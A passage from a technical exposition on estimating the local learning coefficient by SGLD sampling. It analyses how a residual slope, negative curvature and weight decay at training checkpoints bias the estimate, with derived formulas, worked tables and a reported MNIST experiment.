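The step size needs its own check because it affects both numerical error and chain time. Lau and colleagues recommend calculating the probability that a Metropolis test, which corrects numerical errors by rejecting some steps, would accept each step, and aiming for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. The step size should be reduced if the average is below this range and can be increased if it is above, although their instructions reverse these adjustments. Reducing the step size shortens the chain time and strengthens the effective localization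 unless the number of steps is increased by the same factor.

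## When the centre is not a minimum

The formulas so far mostly assume that the loss has no slope at w*. Trained networks usually have some slope left because, as Barajas-Solano points out, stochastic optimizers don't reliably reach an exact minimum. Researchers who track the estimate over training also compute it at checkpoints where the loss is still falling fast. The local learning coefficient is undefined at such a point, since every ball around it contains parameters with lower loss. The estimator still returns a number, but the slope can determine most of its value.

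### A purely linear loss

Suppose the loss is exactly linear around w* with gradient g, and write x for w − w*. The localized posterior is then proportional to

exp(−t·g·x − (γ/2)·‖x‖²).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −(γ/2)·‖x + t·g/γ‖² plus a constant. The samples therefore have their usual variance of 1/γ in each direction, but their mean moves downhill from w* to w* − t·g/γ. The loss there is lower by t·‖g‖²/γ, and multiplying by t gives

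λ̂ = −t²·‖g‖²/γ.

Cai gives the same formula in terms of the Gaussian's width. The estimate is negative for any nonzero slope, and its size is inversely proportional to γ. With t = 10⁴ and a gradient of norm 0.01, the estimate is −10,000 at γ = 1 and −1 at γ = 10,000.

The variance-based estimator gives +t²·‖g‖²/γ for the same loss, because the samples spread up and down the slope and their losses vary. A user could mistake this positive number for a learning coefficient.

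A short run limits how far the samples drift. If γ is negligible, their mean displacement after chain time τ is −t·g·τ/2, so the estimate at the end of the run is −t²·‖g‖²·τ/2. Exact sampling would give the same value if γ were 2/τ. Carroll and colleagues used γ = 0.01 and t = 30 for their checkpoints, with 4,000 steps of size 0.00005. For a linear loss with a gradient of norm 0.1, these settings would give an estimate of −900 under exact sampling but only −0.9 at the end of the run.

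Negative estimates can also come from a chain that crosses into a lower basin, which Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) observed in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the centre. That rule doesn't work on a slope. If the loss is linear, it would discard practically every chain, because more than half of the samples have a lower loss than the centre at every γ. The loss trace helps to tell the two causes apart, because on a slope the loss falls from the first steps, while a crossing usually appears as a sudden drop later.

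### Slope and curvature together

Now let the loss have slope g_i and curvature h_i along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. The samples in that direction have mean −t·g_i/(t·h_i + γ) and variance 1/(t·h_i + γ). Substituting these into t times the mean of g_i·x_i + ½·h_i·x_i², and summing over directions, gives

λ̂ = ½·Σ t·h_i/(t·h_i + γ) − ½·Σ t²·g_i²·(t·h_i + 2γ)/(t·h_i + γ)².

The first sum is the quadratic formula for a minimum, and the second is the effect of the slope. In a direction with curvature far above γ/t, the slope lowers the estimate by t·g_i²/(2h_i), which is t times the drop in loss from w* to the bottom of the parabola. γ makes no difference here because the samples have reached the bottom. In a direction with curvature far below γ/t, the slope lowers the estimate by t²·g_i²/γ, as it would for a linear loss.

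Suppose t = 10⁴ and the loss has 200 directions of curvature 1, 200 directions of curvature 0.001, and one direction with no curvature and a slope of 0.01. Without the slope, the learning coefficient would be 200.

| γ | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.001 | Slope | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 90.9 | −10,000 | −9,809 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 50.0 | −1,000 | −850 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 9.1 | −100 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 | −10 | 82 |
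| 10,000 | 50.0 | 0.1 | −1 | 49 |

The slope dominates at small γ, because its term grows like 1/γ as γ shrinks, while each curved direction can add at most ½. The contributions from the slope and the curved directions roughly cancel at γ = 100. Above that the estimate is positive, but it never gets near 200. When the slope's contribution has shrunk to −10, the 200 weakly curved directions together contribute 1, rather than their maximum of 100.

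Raising γ makes the total positive here only because the slope and the strong curvature are in different directions. In a single direction with positive curvature, the contribution is positive only if t·g_i²/h_i is below a limit that falls from 1 to ½ as γ rises. A larger γ can therefore shrink a negative contribution towards zero but can't make it positive.

If γ is far above t·h_i in every direction, the formula becomes

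λ̂ ≈ (t/γ)·(½·tr(H) − t·‖g‖²).

In this regime γ changes only the size of the estimate, while t helps determine its sign. For the variance-based estimator, by contrast, Cai shows that under strong localization the slope term falls like 1/γ and the curvature term like 1/γ², so tightening the Gaussian turns the estimator into a measure of the gradient's norm.

Mid-training checkpoints can also have directions in which the loss curves downwards. In such a direction h_i is negative, and its term in the first sum is −½·t·|h_i|/(γ − t·|h_i|). This term is −½ at γ = 2t·|h_i| and goes to minus infinity as γ falls towards t·|h_i|. Cai notes that below that value the quadratic approximation has no normalizable posterior. Only the higher-order terms of the real loss then keep the samples from diverging.

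### Avoiding negative estimates

If a user raises γ until the negative values disappear, the estimate no longer includes directions with curvature below γ/t, and the user can no longer tell from it that the centre is not a minimum.

Elliott and colleagues describe this tradeoff. The sampler ends up training the model when localization is weak, nβ is high and the step size is small. If localization is strong and nβ is low, the samples' regret stays so close to its value at the centre that noise dominates the difference. They settled on γ = 200 and nβ = 1,000. At these settings, a linear slope of norm 0.01 would lower the estimate by 0.5 under exact sampling.

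*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses a much larger value, γ = 10,000, for checkpoints throughout training. It says its settings follow the recommendations of Lau and colleagues, although they advise a γ between 1 and 10 for problematic runs. As a check, the paper repeated the estimate five times at each of three checkpoints of its smallest model, and the results varied by less than 5%. But strong localization produces this agreement regardless of the shape of the loss, because every run then samples nearly the same Gaussian.

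Lowering t is often a better remedy, since the slope term for a linear loss grows like t². *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) recommends the smallest γ that keeps chains from escaping to better optima, and warns that settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints. It also replaces n with the minibatch size m and samples at t = m/log m. For its language models m was 100, so t was about 22. At γ = 100, a linear slope of norm 0.1 would then lower the estimate by about 0.05. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the same formula gives a reduction of 520,000, but it doesn't apply there because the samples would leave the region where the loss is linear.

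Lowering t also raises the curvature threshold γ/t, so the estimate loses detail, as described earlier. Chen and Murfet think this loss of detail explains why estimates can be reliable at parameters that don't strictly minimize the population loss. A network that hasn't yet learned the weaker patterns in the data could be close to a minimum of a loss that leaves those patterns out, even though the full loss still has a slope there. This explanation fits better when a network has finished one stage of learning than when its loss is falling quickly.

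Ji and colleagues used the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss. This loss has its minimum at the checkpoint, so under exact sampling the estimate cannot be negative for any γ. But the estimate then describes how tightly the parameters must stay in place to preserve the checkpoint's predictions, including the wrong ones, rather than how they fit the data.

### Five MNIST networks over 100 epochs

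Cai trained five small ReLU networks on MNIST with plain stochastic gradient descent and saved a checkpoint after each of 100 epochs. At every checkpoint, Cai ran five sampling chains at t = 10⁴ and set the Gaussian's width to the root-mean-square size of the network's parameters, so γ changed during training whenever that size did.

The standard estimate averaged −3,161 at epoch 1, 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100, and became positive between epochs 8 and 9. At the random initialization and at epoch 1, the sampler was mostly training the network. Dividing the epoch 1 estimate by t shows that the samples' mean loss was 0.32 below the training loss of 0.79, at about 0.48, a level that ordinary training reached during the second epoch. At the random initialization the estimate was −15,513, which means that the samples' mean loss was 0.75, slightly lower than the loss after one epoch of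 training.

When the centre is not a minimum, the estimate depends strongly on the baseline. Cai computed it from the same samples with two other baselines, the lowest average loss along the chain and the lowest one found from the final checkpoint. At epoch 1 these gave 235 and 4,323, while the standard estimate was −3,161. In all five networks, the standard estimate rose from epoch 40 to epoch 100 while the other two fell.

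Cai also used the variance-based estimator with minibatch noise subtracted, and repeated the measurements with the Gaussian at half, twice and four times its main width. Doubling the width divides γ by 4. The last two columns show the change from epoch 40 to epoch 100.

| Relative width | Variance, epoch 1 | Variance, epoch 40 | Variance, epoch 100 | Late change, variance | Late change, standard |
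|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 | +6 | +48 |
| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | +48 | +121 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 | +101 | +261 |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 | +53 | +417 |

The variance-based estimate fell and then rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width, and the standard estimate rose late in all 20. The noise correction was important for this consistency, because without it the average late change in the variance was −346 at the narrowest width and +76 at the widest.

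The magnitudes depended on the width. At epoch 40 the variance-based estimate grew 13-fold from the narrowest width to the widest, and the late rise in the standard estimate grew almost ninefold. If the loss were linear, the variance-based estimate would grow fourfold with each doubling of the width, but at epoch 40 it grew by factors of 2.8, 2.6 and 1.8. At epoch 1 it hardly changed, which suggests that the samples had moved well beyond the region where the loss is approximately linear. So neither 65 nor 840 is a learning coefficient for these networks, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer one width over the others.

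Even the stable directions may come partly from the slope. To check this, Cai computed the full gradient at the checkpoint and split each sampled loss into a linear part and a remainder. At the main width, t² times the variance of the linear part fell by 167 between epochs 40 and 100, so it was at least 167 at epoch 40, when the whole corrected estimate was 180. The linear part and the remainder are correlated, so their variances don't add up to the total. For a quadratic loss, the formula for slope and curvature implies that a fall of 167 raises λ̂ by between 83 and 167. The standard estimate rose by 121, so a fading slope could account for all of the rise, with no increase in the number of constrained directions.

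With the linear part removed, the variance of the remainder changed by −65 ± 119 over the same period and rose in only two of the five networks. At the widest setting it changed by about −9,000, and the spread between networks was nearly as large. Cai concludes that subtracting the linear part doesn't isolate curvature, and presents the rise as a property of the measurement at a stated width rather than of a learning coefficient.

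### Minima of the training loss

The theory defines λ(w*) at a minimum of the population loss, but training is meant to find a minimum of the training loss. Lau and colleagues worried that using the same data to find w* and to estimate its coefficient might distort the result.

For the estimator, a minimum of the training loss is often a better centre than the population minimum. At the population minimum, the training loss has a small random slope. If the model can reproduce the data distribution exactly, this slope lowers each steep direction's contribution by β/2 on average, as in the monomial test. The average contribution falls from 0.50 to 0.46 with a million examples and β = 1/log n, and to zero with β = 1. At a minimum of the training loss, the slope is absent and each steep direction contributes the full 0.50.

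The estimates for deep linear networks stayed accurate when Lau and colleagues replaced the true parameters with trained ones, found by 50,000 steps of gradient descent with momentum. However, they generated the labels without noise, so the true parameters also have zero training loss and are minima of both losses. The comparison shows that whatever slope remained after training did little harm, but it can't show what happens when a network has fitted noise in its training data.

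Estimating on new data can reintroduce a slope. Hoogland and colleagues sampled their language models' losses on a separate set of a million lines of text. With a million examples each for training and estimation, a slope caused only by sampling noise would lower each steep direction's contribution by a negligible 0.00002 or so at t = 22. A network that has memorized its training examples may have a much larger slope on new data, and the sampler would then lower the loss by undoing some of the memorization.

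### Weight decay

Weight decay leaves a slope even when training converges perfectly. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty α·‖w‖², with α up to 0.1, but left the penalty out when they sampled. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the gradient of the cross-entropy alone is −2α·w*. The samples can therefore lower the cross-entropy by letting the weights grow, and for a linear loss the estimate would be

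λ̂ = −4·α²·t²·‖w*‖²/γ.

Their runs were too short for the samples to slide that far. At their chain time of 0.0001, the slope acted as if γ were about 20,000 instead of 1. For α = 0.01 and weights of norm 10, the slope would lower the estimate by about 41. (In layers followed by batch normalization, the scale of the weights doesn't affect the output, so the norm should include only the other parameters.)

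Lau and colleagues found lower estimates under stronger regularization and took this as evidence of simpler networks. The slope term also lowers the estimate as the regularization strength α increases, because its size grows with α² unless the weights shrink in proportion. This effect may be small compared with the differences they found, but the experiment doesn't separate it from a real change in the coefficient.

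Adding the penalty to the loss throughout would remove the slope but create another problem. The penalty gives every direction an extra curvature of 2α, so with exact sampling and enough data the estimate would approach half the number of parameters, however degenerate the network is. A better option is to include the penalty in the sampled distribution but average only the cross-entropy. For a quadratic loss, the samples are then centred on w*, the slope cancels, and

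λ̂ = ½·Σ t·h_i/(t·h_i + 2α·t + γ).

This is the formula for a minimum with γ replaced by γ + 2α·t. For ResNet18 with α = 0.01 and t = 4,600, the penalty adds 92 to a γ of 1. The penalty also keeps the curvature threshold at or above 2α, regardless of the amount of data.
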